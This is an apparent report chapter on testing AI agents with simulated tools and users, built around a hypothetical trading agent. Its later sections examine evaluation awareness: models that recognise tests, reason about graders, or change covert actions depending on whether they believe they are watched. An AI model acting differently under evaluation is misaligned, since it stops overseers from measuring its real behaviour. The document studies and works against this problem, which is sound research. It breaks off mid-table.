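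The judge may also have missed clues that another would find. It used the same model as the simulator, so it could overlook the simulator's mistakes. Williams and colleagues improved both prompts over eight rounds, which made the judge stronger but also fitted the simulator to that judge. An average near 50 percent could hide some kinds of task in which the simulation is obvious, if the judge is wrong more than half the time on others. The real turns came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, so the pairs differed in model as well as in tools.

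The test covered only the final turn, so it provides little evidence about errors that build up over a long session. Most companies don't keep the full state of every system their agents touch, so few could repeat the test with the same aids. A more direct test is to run the same model with real tools and with simulated ones, then compare its actions. Williams and colleagues also made this comparison for rates of misbehavior.

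### Scores on simulated and real tools

Two studies from 2026 compared whole tasks on simulated and real systems. *C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same 50 tasks, first with live services such as email and code hosting, then with a language model imitating them. The simulator received a hand-written description of each category of tool, some examples, and a log of the session to keep its answers consistent.

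Xi and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.883 between the simulated and real results, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. But their published tables give that figure only when the simulated ranking is compared with the live scores after the first turn. With the final live scores, the correlation is 0.60. GPT-5.2 ranked seventh of nine with the live services but third with the simulated ones, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from first to fourth. GPT-4o mini came last in both, which raises the correlation but is expected of a much weaker model. A team choosing between two similar versions of an agent could easily pick the wrong one if it relied on a simulator with this level of agreement.

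Long and colleagues used two text games, ALFWorld (household tasks) and SciWorld (science experiments). An agent attempted each task in the real game and again in a simulated version. The researchers then replayed the actions from the simulated run, unchanged, in the real game.

| Game and simulator | Success in the real game | Success in the simulator | Simulated actions replayed in the real game |
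|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompted model | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, prompted model | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

Almost none of the action sequences that succeeded in the prompted model's simulation of ALFWorld worked in the real game, although the first two columns alone would suggest that the model was an excellent simulator. In one run, the agent tried to put down a box of tissues with the command "put", which the game doesn't support. The prompted model reported success and stayed consistent with that mistake for the rest of the run. Trace2Env correctly reported that nothing had happened, and the agent went on to find the right command, "move".

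The 3 percent figure shows that the simulator accepted actions that the real system would refuse. It doesn't mean that the agent would fail nearly every real task, since the agent succeeded in 93 percent of them when it interacted with the real game. A replay can't adapt, so one invalid command may ruin the whole sequence. For a team testing a release, accepting invalid actions is the more dangerous kind of error because it hides failures. A simulated broker of this sort might accept an order for "$1,000 of Acme" even though the real tool takes only a number of shares, and the agent would pass without having to convert dollars to shares.

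Text games are much simpler than most production systems, and Long and colleagues used only 100 tasks from ALFWorld and 40 from SciWorld. Their replay check would still be easy to apply elsewhere. If the broker offers a practice account, the trading team could take a sample of simulated runs, set the account to each run's starting state, and send it the same calls. Any call that succeeded in the simulation but fails in the practice account points to a rule the simulator is missing.

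## Simulating the users

A simulated broker can answer the trading agent's calls, but a new version of the agent may also ask the customer a question the old one never asked, such as which account to sell from. The recorded conversation has no reply to it, so developers use a simulated user, a language model that plays the person the agent is serving. The simulated user must behave enough like the original customer to preserve what made the recorded conversation difficult for the agent.

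### Building a user from the failed conversation

The developers give the model a description of the customer that the agent can't see. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) lists the usual contents: a persona, the information the user does and doesn't have, a goal, and instructions for the task. The constructed trade contains only one message from the customer, so some details below are hypothetical.

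| Part | In the trading example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Raise about $1,000 in cash by selling Acme |
| Facts known | The sum she needs, and that she owns Acme |
| Facts withheld | Which account to use, and that she means dollars and not shares; she says so only if the agent asks |
| Manner | Short messages, no greeting, in a hurry |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the agent reports the sale, or give up after three questions |

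The description should leave out the share price and the correct answer of five shares, because the original customer knew neither and the model might mention them.

The simulated user's goal has to come from the customer's own words rather than from the old agent's reading of them. But the simulator can't just repeat her original lines. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) points out that a replay should preserve the original user's needs while responding to an agent that may act differently. Some prompts therefore describe the goal and include an old conversation as a model of style, as one in *ChatChecker* (2025) does. This is risky for a failed conversation because the transcript may contain facts that the customer gave only after several questions, and the simulated user could reveal them too early.

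Suppose a repaired agent asks, "Shall I sell 1,000 shares?" A careful customer would say no, but a hurried one might see the familiar number and say yes. If the simulated user always notices the mistake, a confirmation question will look like a complete repair. Developers should set the simulated user's attentiveness before running the test, preferably using production records of how often customers corrected a wrong confirmation.

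The rule for ending a conversation matters for similar reasons. According to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026), the simulated user in τ-bench, a widely used benchmark in which agents serve airline and retail customers, ends the conversation only when its goal is satisfied, whereas real customers also lose patience. Chen studied 2,790 conversations between a sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At chosen points, a language model received the real conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. Among customers who never bought, 25.1 percent of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of the simulated ones. Telling the model that it could lose interest mostly made its simulations of eventual buyers too reluctant. The evidence comes from one service, and a language model classified the messages, though the result held when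 Chen used a different model to classify them.

Simulated users can also talk for too long. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), real conversations averaged 4.3 turns, while those with a simulated user prompted with a scenario averaged 8.6. Adding a length limit to the prompt brought the average down to 4.5. An agent that avoids the bad trade by asking six questions before every sale might do well with a simulated customer who answers every one.

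### When a helpful user removes the failure

Language models learn to be clear and helpful, which makes them poor at playing people who aren't. Suppose the simulated customer writes, "Sell about $1,000 of Acme. That's dollars, not shares, so around five shares." The agent places the right order and passes. But in the hypothetical diagnosis, adding "which is about five shares" made the failure disappear. The simulated user has added the same information, so the test no longer contains the difficulty that made the agent fail.

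Jain and Sandhu measured how often simulated users make such faults. They kept the same GPT-5.5 agent and had seven models play the user in 375 telecom, airline, retail and banking tasks. The instructions told each user to wait for the agent to ask before giving information. The most common fault was volunteering it early, with 480 cases in 2,618 conversations. One telecom customer opened with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to request.

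When the simulated user disclosed information early, the agent's success rate changed by only about four percentage points on average, and not always in the same direction. Yet in 24.4 percent of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the user had broken its instructions in some way. In successful conversations where the user said too much, the agent made about one fewer tool call and still got full credit.

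The effect on the trade would probably be larger, because the simulated customer volunteers the fact that the test depends on. Developers can search the customer's messages for a number of shares or an unrequested remark about units, and separately report the runs that contain either.

Jain and Sandhu measured whether the simulated users followed their instructions, which is different from whether they resembled people. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the criteria and graded the users against them, but it missed some faults. In 54 telecom conversations, the simulated user failed to take a required action, such as changing a phone setting. Claude had passed 23 of these conversations on every criterion.

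### The same tasks with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines how simulated users differ from people. Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with 451 people recruited online. Each person received a written goal, played the customer, and then filled in a survey. Three separate groups covered the same 165 tasks, producing 495 conversations. Zhou and colleagues then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

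They compared people and models on four dimensions of behavior.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety | 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, against 1.0% of GPT-4o's |
| Information pattern | How much the user reveals, and how early | UserLM-8B gave 4.8 identifiers per message, such as order numbers; people gave 2.6 |
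| Clarification | Uncertainty, questions and pushback | GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of messages, people in 7.3% |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations and changes of approach | GPT-4o changed approach in 19.1% of messages, people in 8.4% |

The score for each feature is twice the smaller value divided by the sum of both values, multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means the two values are equal. People were polite in 15.3 percent of messages and GPT-4o in 49.0 percent, so the politeness score is 2 × 15.3 ÷ (15.3 + 49.0) × 100, or about 48. The score for each dimension, D1 to D4, is the average over its features.

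The User-Sim Index combines these with two other measures:

User-Sim Index = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) ÷ 6

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether the agent succeeds as often with simulated users as with people. Eval measures how closely the simulator's survey answers about the agent match people's answers.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared them with one another. Much of the difference came from communication style, on which DeepSeek scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people and in up to 77.8 percent with a simulated user. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent's job easier than people did.

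The index is rough because it counts words and patterns. The word "instead", for example, registers as a change of approach even if the agent has made no mistake. The human conversations may also be tidier than real ones, since Zhou and colleagues kept only those that an automated judge accepted as good role-play.

The 31 simulators included GPT models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.1, Claude models from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini models from 2.0 Flash to 3.1 Pro, nine open models and four specialized ones. Some evidence suggests that newer models are still too easy on the agent. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash play τ-bench customers for a GPT-5.5 agent, which succeeded 82.4–84.4 percent of the time. They report that it succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. Zhou and colleagues obtained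 the same figure with a GPT-5.2 agent, so if Phan and colleagues reused it, part of the gap would reflect a better agent.

### Stronger models are not reliably better users

A stronger model may not simulate customers better. Zhou and colleagues compared each model's score on the index with its general ability, as rated by users of a public chatbot comparison site, and found a reliable relationship only in the GPT family. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. Training a model to be a better assistant doesn't necessarily teach it to act vague, forgetful or annoyed.

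The model that resembles people most closely is not always the best one for predicting an agent's success. DeepSeek-V3.1 ranked first on the index, with a calibration error of 0.119. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 on the index but had a lower calibration error of 0.081, the same as the error between groups of people. Developers who want to know how often an agent will fail should check the calibration error separately.

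### How the calibration error works

To calculate this error, researchers sort the tasks into groups by difficulty. In each group, they take the gap between the agent's success rate with simulated users and with people, ignoring which is higher. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups. In this hypothetical example there are 100 tasks in two groups:

| Tasks | Success with people | Success with simulated users | Gap | Contribution |
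|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easier | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| 40 harder | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |

The calibration error is 14 percentage points. But the agent succeeds 68 percent of the time overall with people and 66 percent with simulated users, so a team that compared only these averages would think the simulation was nearly perfect. The team would overrate the agent on easy requests and might spend weeks fixing failures that real customers seldom experience on hard ones.

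### Automatic scores and customers' opinions

τ-bench gives the agent a reward of 1 if the database ends up in the expected state and 0 if it doesn't. Zhou and colleagues compared these rewards with people's own answers about whether the agent had completed their task. People judged 70.6 percent of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful. Of those with a reward of 1, they judged 33 percent to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

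Both the database check and people's judgments can be wrong. The check may reject a valid solution that the benchmark's designers didn't think of, and τ-bench has known errors in its tasks and rewards. τ-bench also gives the same reward for completing a request and for correctly refusing one, although a refused customer doesn't get what they asked for. People can't see the database, so a customer who reads "Your Acme sale is complete" may report a success even though the agent sold 1,000 shares, the wrong amount. The test of this trade should therefore rely on the order log for the amount sold. Disagreements are still useful because they show where someone should check the rule for passing.

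A simulated user's ratings shouldn't replace customers' opinions. When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey, it rated the agent higher than people did, by 18 percent of the rating scale overall and by 55 percent for how human the agent seemed.

### People in four countries

Customers also differ from one another. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play retail customers from τ-bench. Each person attempted four of 18 tasks, which were spread evenly over six levels of difficulty. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the simulated user that was compared with these people.

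Before that comparison, they ran all 115 retail tasks with four different models as the user. The agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 percent when Sonnet 4.5 did. Changing only the user model caused this difference of nearly 9 points, which is large enough to hide the effect of a repair or be mistaken for one. Developers comparing two versions of an agent should therefore use the same simulated user for both.

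The simulation matched some groups much better than others. Seshadri and colleagues divided the American participants into white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
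| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference in success between the two American groups remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55, although only 22 participants in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The differences in success between countries were not significant.

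Simple changes to the prompt helped some groups and hurt others. Asking the simulated user to be less polite reduced the calibration error for Indian participants by 6.2 points but raised it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4. Giving the simulated user a local name and city improved the fit for India by 7.9 points and worsened it for Kenya by 8.6. A team whose customers speak several varieties of English can't assume that one simulated customer, or one corrected prompt, will represent them all.

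Seshadri and colleagues also reviewed 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers, and judged who had caused each failure. The agent was at fault in 48.9 percent of the simulated conversations and 24.5 percent of the human ones. The human customers were at fault in 62.2 percent of theirs, often because they were ambiguous or followed only part of the task. Developers who relied on simulation would therefore focus more on errors in the agent's execution and less on its trouble with unclear requests, the kind of failure the trading family tests.

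### Does simulation flatter the agent?

Zhou and colleagues found that most simulated users made the agent look better, but Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation understated its success on the hardest tasks.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks | 165 airline and retail | 18 retail, balanced by difficulty |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (United States) |
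| Success with simulated users | Up to 77.8% | 50.0% |

In both studies, the agent succeeded more often on average with simulated users than with real ones, though only by about five points in the second. The findings differ on the hardest tasks, where GPT-4o never succeeded with a simulated user but succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with Americans. On tasks of moderate difficulty, it succeeded 60 percent of the time in simulation and 39.0 percent with people.

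Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how Seshadri and colleagues selected them. They labeled a task hardest if the agent failed it in all five simulated runs, then used the same runs to calculate its simulated success rate. An agent with a true success rate of 30 percent on a task would still fail it five times in a row about 17 percent of the time, so new simulated runs of these tasks would probably have included some successes. Developers underestimate the old agent's success rate in the same way when they keep only the variants it failed. Selection doesn't so easily explain the gap on moderate tasks.

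The size of the error also depends on the customers. For speakers of Standard American English, the simulated average of 50.0 percent was almost the same as the real 50.6 percent, even though the calibration error was 11.7 points. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the simulated average was more than 10 points too high, so developers can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount.

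### Profiles from real conversations

The obvious remedy is to tell the simulated user to act more like a person, but such instructions are hard to calibrate. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) uses a prompt that describes how people make typos and spread information over several messages, and includes a warning not to overdo it. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people. But the share of messages showing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the 6 percent for people, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

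Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, replaced general instructions with ones based on habits observed in real people. They used GPT-4o to turn each person's messages from WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots, into a profile of up to 15 instructions, producing 7,275 profiles. Most instructions came with quoted examples to show how strong the habit was. One profile includes an instruction to use "hmm" to show hesitation, with the example "hmm i think the older people".

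To test the profiles, Zhu and colleagues recreated 600 real conversations with and without the matching profile, removing quotations that came from the conversation under test. A judge then compared each simulated user with the original on five dimensions. With the profile, the share of matches rose from 24.2 to 45.3 percent. Matches on technical knowledge stayed at 93 percent. On the other four dimensions, which concern manner, the average rose from about 7 to 33 percent, a large improvement, though the simulated user still failed to match the real person about two times in three.

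The profiles also lowered the agent's success on τ-bench by an average of 3.2 points in airline tasks and 3.5 in retail. The effect ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3, depending on the model playing the user. Zhu and colleagues didn't run these tasks with people, so it isn't clear whether the lower scores were more accurate.

Some of the new failures may be faults in the simulation. In one task, the customer wanted to cancel two named reservations. With a terse profile, the simulated user wrote only "proceed with cancelling the reservations as listed", and the agent canceled four. A real customer might be that vague, but the profile had removed facts that defined the task. In the trading example, a terse profile could shorten the request to "sell 1000 acme", which gives no unit and so no longer contains the cause of the failure. Zhu and colleagues separated what the user must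 say from how to say it, but the style sometimes overrode the required content. Developers should check both the description they wrote and the simulated customer's actual messages against the cause pattern.

Vivid emotional instructions can turn the same customer description into a different test depending on which model plays the user. Given a τ-bench instruction to be "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B added stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. WildChat's users skew young and educated, so a broker with older customers would do better to draw user profiles from its own records, after removing personal data.

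### Models trained to act as users

Another approach is to train a model on what people wrote to chatbots rather than on the chatbots' replies. Early results were poor. The four specialized models that Zhou and colleagues tested scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on their index, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the agent's lower success rate to the models' trouble following complex instructions, rather than to greater realism.

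Phan and colleagues report better results from newer models. They trained a 9-billion-parameter user model on human conversations and on people's accounts of why they sent each message. They also trained it to show 13 habits, such as changing requirements partway through or failing to answer a clarifying question. With their model and other trained simulators, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 points of its rate with human users, while the gap was at least 14.9 points with every model that lacked such training. This comparison depends on the same 63.6 percent baseline, and the researchers were testing their own model. A team that adopts a trained user model still has to check that it reproduces the facts of the failed conversation accurately.

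### Checking against people

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area. The trading team could choose four of its 20 scenarios and have five people play the customer in each. If the agent failed 30 percent of the time with the simulated user, anywhere from 2 to 10 failures in these 20 conversations would be consistent with that rate. A check this small can reveal a badly wrong simulator but not a difference of five percentage points.

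People playing the customers should not know about the original mistake, or they may word their requests too carefully. Even then, they are pursuing an assigned goal, and Chen points out that a person told to buy something never really decides against it. These checks are therefore weakest for the stopping rule.

Developers can apply Chen's method to recorded production conversations that weren't used to build the simulator, giving it the start of each one and comparing its next message with the customer's. They can count how often the simulator and the customers each state a number of shares, correct the agent or leave. If a language model does the counting, people should check a sample of its labels. In *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026), people reviewed 500 samples for each measure, and their agreement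 with the automated judge was at least 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

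## When the agent can tell that it is being tested

Suppose a new version of the trading agent converts dollars into shares correctly in all 20 scenarios. The repair may have worked. But the model may instead have suspected a test, perhaps because a simulated customer owned exactly 10,000 shares of a company called Acme, and checked its arithmetic more carefully than it would for a real customer. In that case, it could still sell 1,000 shares in production.

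Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its evaluators, "I think you're testing me". It made similar remarks in about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. Anthropic said it still considered the model safe but needed to make its scenarios more realistic.

Extra care during a test can hide a failure only if the agent is able to do the task. An agent that cannot divide will fail whether or not it suspects a test. But the agent in the hypothetical diagnosis placed the right order in 4 of 20 runs, so it can do the conversion but usually doesn't. If it suspected that someone was checking, it might do the conversion more often.

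### Three measures of recognition

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways. The trading examples are hypothetical.

| Measure | What it captures | In the trading example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether a model can classify a finished transcript as a test when asked | A second copy of the model reads the trade and labels it a test |
| Spoken awareness | Whether the agent says, unasked, that it is in a test | "This account looks made up, so this may be an evaluation" |
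| Reasoning about oversight, or metagaming | Whether the agent thinks about how someone will check its work | "A grader will probably compare the order with the request" |

An agent may recognize a test without saying so. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) therefore treat spoken awareness as a lower bound on how often agents recognize tests, and detection as probably closer to an upper bound. Detection may overstate the problem because asking the agent about a test can raise a suspicion it didn't have while working.

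The two measures can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When the institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 12.5 percent of the tests and Opus 4.6 recognized 45.5 percent. But the share of interactions in which the model raised the possibility of a test unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. A team that tracked only these unprompted mentions would have thought the newer model was worse at recognizing tests.

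Examining a model's internal activity is not yet a reliable way to tell whether it recognizes a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones better than chance in all six open-weight models they studied. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses didn't mention being tested, and the classifier's score for a prompt was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for detecting that recognition from the model's internal activity, and none did so reliably.

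Rates of spoken awareness also depend on the scoring rule. Heidari and colleagues told their judge to choose the lower category when in doubt. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a scoring guide that favors false alarms over misses and counts a remark about a "sandbox" as awareness. Coding agents often do work in sandboxes, so such a remark may just be an accurate description of the agent's environment. Developers can use either rule to compare two versions of an agent, but they shouldn't compare their own rate with one from another study.

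### OpenAI's comparison of tests and real conversations

Williams and colleagues applied all three measures to GPT-5.2 in real ChatGPT conversations, in traditional tests, and in simulated conversations. The traditional tests covered math, difficult questions, coding, cheating on tasks and scheming against the developers. For each simulated conversation, GPT-5.2 wrote a new final reply to a real conversation.

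| Measure | Traditional tests | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Spoken awareness | 1.20–26.80% (cheating and scheming tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

In the simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of their production values. The detection rate was therefore somewhere between about 2 and 14 percent, still far below 98.9 percent.

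The detector was also GPT-5.2, in a separate call that saw only the transcript. This is sensible for finding out what GPT-5.2 could notice, but another model may notice other things. The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the production conversations it mislabeled came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

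A trading scenario written as a short message from a customer has none of those features, so developers shouldn't expect a detector to catch 99 percent of such scenarios. They also can't assume the rate will be as low as it was for the simulated conversations, which contained real users' words up to the last reply. The ChatGPT sample also left out Codex sessions. Developers can therefore learn little from the comparison about agents that spend a long session with simulated tools.

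### Where generated variants fall

Generated variants lie between the two. They begin with a real failure, but the developers or a language model invent the new account, wording and tool responses. Each invented detail can add a cue that the agent is being tested. This is an inference from OpenAI's results, since Williams and colleagues did not test such variants.

Small details can tell an agent that it is being tested. A scoring guide in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) lists telephone numbers such as (555) 555-5555, a chief executive called John Smith, and tool results that contain suspiciously convenient information. "Acme" would probably belong on the list, because programmers have long used it as a placeholder. If 20 accounts all held exactly 10,000 shares, an agent that sees one account at a time wouldn't notice, but it might notice that a price lookup always costs a round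 number.

Lim and Neo (2026) made the closest measurement in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took 100 recorded sessions between people and coding agents, cut each one partway through, and had a language model simulate the rest, including the user's messages and the tools' responses. In one scenario, the agent finds that a file it needs to edit is locked. They tested three models on three scenarios per session, for 900 runs in all.

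Lim and Neo checked the realism of 90 of these runs, from ten sessions, using the realism win rate. As in OpenAI's test of its tool simulator, a judge compares a simulated transcript with a real one, and the win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge finds the simulated one more realistic.

| Transcript | Win rate against other real sessions |
|---|---|
| The original sessions | 0.43 |
| Real beginning, invented continuation | 0.42 |
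| Invented from the start | 0.29 |

The invented continuations barely reduced realism. The agents also rarely said that they might be in a test, with possible signs of this in 5 of the 900 runs and in 1 of the 100 original sessions. In one of the five, the model Kimi K3 remarked that an invented identifier looked like a "fake mocked value".

These figures may overstate how realistic the simulated continuations are. The judge read the real beginning along with the continuation, which lasted at most three exchanges, so much of what it judged could have been real. The judge may also have been poor at telling simulated transcripts from real ones. Lim and Neo's scenarios invented from the start won 29 percent of the time, while similar scenarios won only 1–14 percent of the time in Ahlqvist and colleagues' study, which used stronger models as judges. This comparison is rough because the two studies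 used different real transcripts.

The result is a reason to prefer variants in the trading family that branch off late in the original conversation. If the customer had discussed other stocks for 20 messages, developers could keep those messages and change only the final request.

### Suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings

A model can suspect a test because of what it has to do or because of how the simulated world looks. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They summarized real coding tasks from their institute's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had models do the same tasks in a simulation with realistic instructions and tools. When models compared the simulated transcripts with the real ones, the best model picked out the simulation 62 percent of the time, and most did worse than chance. The same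 simulation was much easier to recognize when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research.

Newer models seem harder to fool, even with ordinary tasks. Ahlqvist and colleagues started simulations from the first message of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each result with the original. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 was the judge, the simulations' win rate stayed below 20 percent with either of their two methods for improving realism. Starting from a real task helps, but the rest of the session also has to look realistic.

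A task that makes the model suspicious is less of a worry when it comes from production. Souly and colleagues point out that a request that makes a model suspicious in a test will also do so in real use, so the test is still fair. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes labeled real conversations as tests, particularly harmful or odd ones. A trading team should therefore run its detector on production conversations as well. If it flags 10 percent of real sales and 12 percent of simulated ones, the simulation has added only 2 percentage points.

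Selling $1,000 of stock is a mundane request, so most of the cues that reveal a test in the trading family would come from the request's surroundings, which developers can improve. Kissane and colleagues gave the model that generates the scenarios real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In tests of whether a coding agent cheats on an impossible task, the average win rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The trading team already has the agent's production prompt and tool definitions, and copying them exactly is probably the easiest improvement.

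### Filtering scenarios for realism

Several teams check generated scenarios before using them. For *SchemeArena* (2026), a language model rated 200 scenarios on 14 criteria, including whether the task was feasible and matched real practice, and people checked 40. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), people reviewed every generated scenario, and a separate group rated their realism at 4.10 out of 5. Such reviews catch nonsensical scenarios, but they don't show whether the model under test would recognize a scenario as a test, since a model may notice an odd identifier that a human reader would skip.

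Other filters work during the run. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), one model generates a scenario and simulates the user and the tools while another model responds. A third model checks each generated message before it goes out and sends it back for rewriting if it seems implausible. On Claude models, this filter lowered spoken awareness by a median of 37.2 percent from its earlier rate. Rewriting the scenario descriptions by hand, with more specific names and background, lowered it by 21.7 percent, and using both methods lowered it by 47.3 percent.

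Ahlqvist and colleagues went further and used the tested model as the critic. For every message, their system does the following:

1. The simulating model writes four candidate messages.
2. A copy of the tested model says what would make each one look more like real use.
3. The simulating model revises the candidates twice, and the copy picks the more realistic version each time.
4. The four survivors compete in pairs, and the winner goes into the conversation.

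| Tested model | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Despite the improvement, all four models could still usually tell that they were being tested. The more realistic conversations also drifted away from the situation they were supposed to test, which is a serious problem for scenario families. With GPT-5.5 as the critic, the score for staying on the intended scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. Only about 9 percent of GPT-5.5's critiques took the purpose of the test into account, compared with 49 percent of Opus 4.8's.

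Anthropic had a related problem. Its edits made the opportunities for misbehavior less conspicuous, and some models didn't notice them. The tests then recorded less misbehavior, even though those models never had to decide whether to misbehave.

In the trading example, a critic might object that real customers usually check the price before they sell. The revised customer might then volunteer the number of shares, like an overly helpful simulated user. Developers should therefore check each scenario against the cause pattern after the realism filter has run.

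### Does recognition change what the agent does?

Whether an agent recognizes a test matters for a release decision only if it affects the agent's behavior. Models that often mention tests also tend to behave more safely, but this alone doesn't show that one causes the other, because a cautious model may do both. Better evidence comes from changing whether the model believes it is being tested and checking whether its behavior changes.

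Donnelly and colleagues summarize several such experiments. Schoen and colleagues (2025) changed how often models took covert actions by inserting or removing reasoning about being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal activity to strengthen or weaken their awareness of a test. This changed safety-related behavior, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. By contrast, Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted and removed statements of test awareness in open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers.

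Making tests more realistic has also had mixed results. When Kissane and colleagues raised the win rate to 32.8 percent, Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating did not change significantly. Anthropic also found that most models misbehaved at broadly similar rates before and after its changes. But a judge could still identify most of Kissane and colleagues' tests, and the team notes that a model might change its behavior only when it is almost certain. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that concerning behavior became more frequent in three of their models and less frequent in GPT-5.5. Their method also made the scenarios subtler and longer, so these changes can't be attributed to recognition alone.

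Most of this work concerns cheating, sabotage and other misconduct. None of these experiments tested an honest mistake, such as confusing dollars with shares. A model would probably hide a deliberate act more readily than a careless one, but a model that can tell it is being tested might also pay more attention and so make fewer careless mistakes.

The trading team can run a version of the experiment itself by giving the agent the same scenarios with and without a sentence in its instructions saying that this is an evaluation. If wrong orders fell from 16 in 20 runs to 4, the team would know that awareness of being tested can suppress this failure, and would have reason to doubt a clean result. If they stayed at 16, the agent might not have registered the sentence. In Donnelly and colleagues' specially trained model, a similar sentence raised the rate of section signs from 5.0 to 94.3 percent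 on a set of harmful requests, but only from 0.2 to 0.4 percent on one set of agent tasks.

If the new version makes no wrong orders in either condition, the experiment is inconclusive, because the agent may have recognized the test both times. Running the old version in the simulation provides a partial check. If it gets the order wrong about as often as it did with real customers, the simulation reproduces the failure, at least for that model. This may not hold for the new version, because a newer model may be better at recognizing the test, as Opus 4.6 was.

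## Measuring whether simulated results hold in production

Rerunning the old trading agent in the simulation is a first check of transfer, the degree to which simulated results hold in production. How closely the simulation must match production depends on what the developers want to claim. A simulation accurate enough to reveal that the new version still confuses dollars with shares may be useless for predicting how many customers will lose money.

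### Four claims and their measures

| Claim | In the trading example | How to measure transfer |
|---|---|---|
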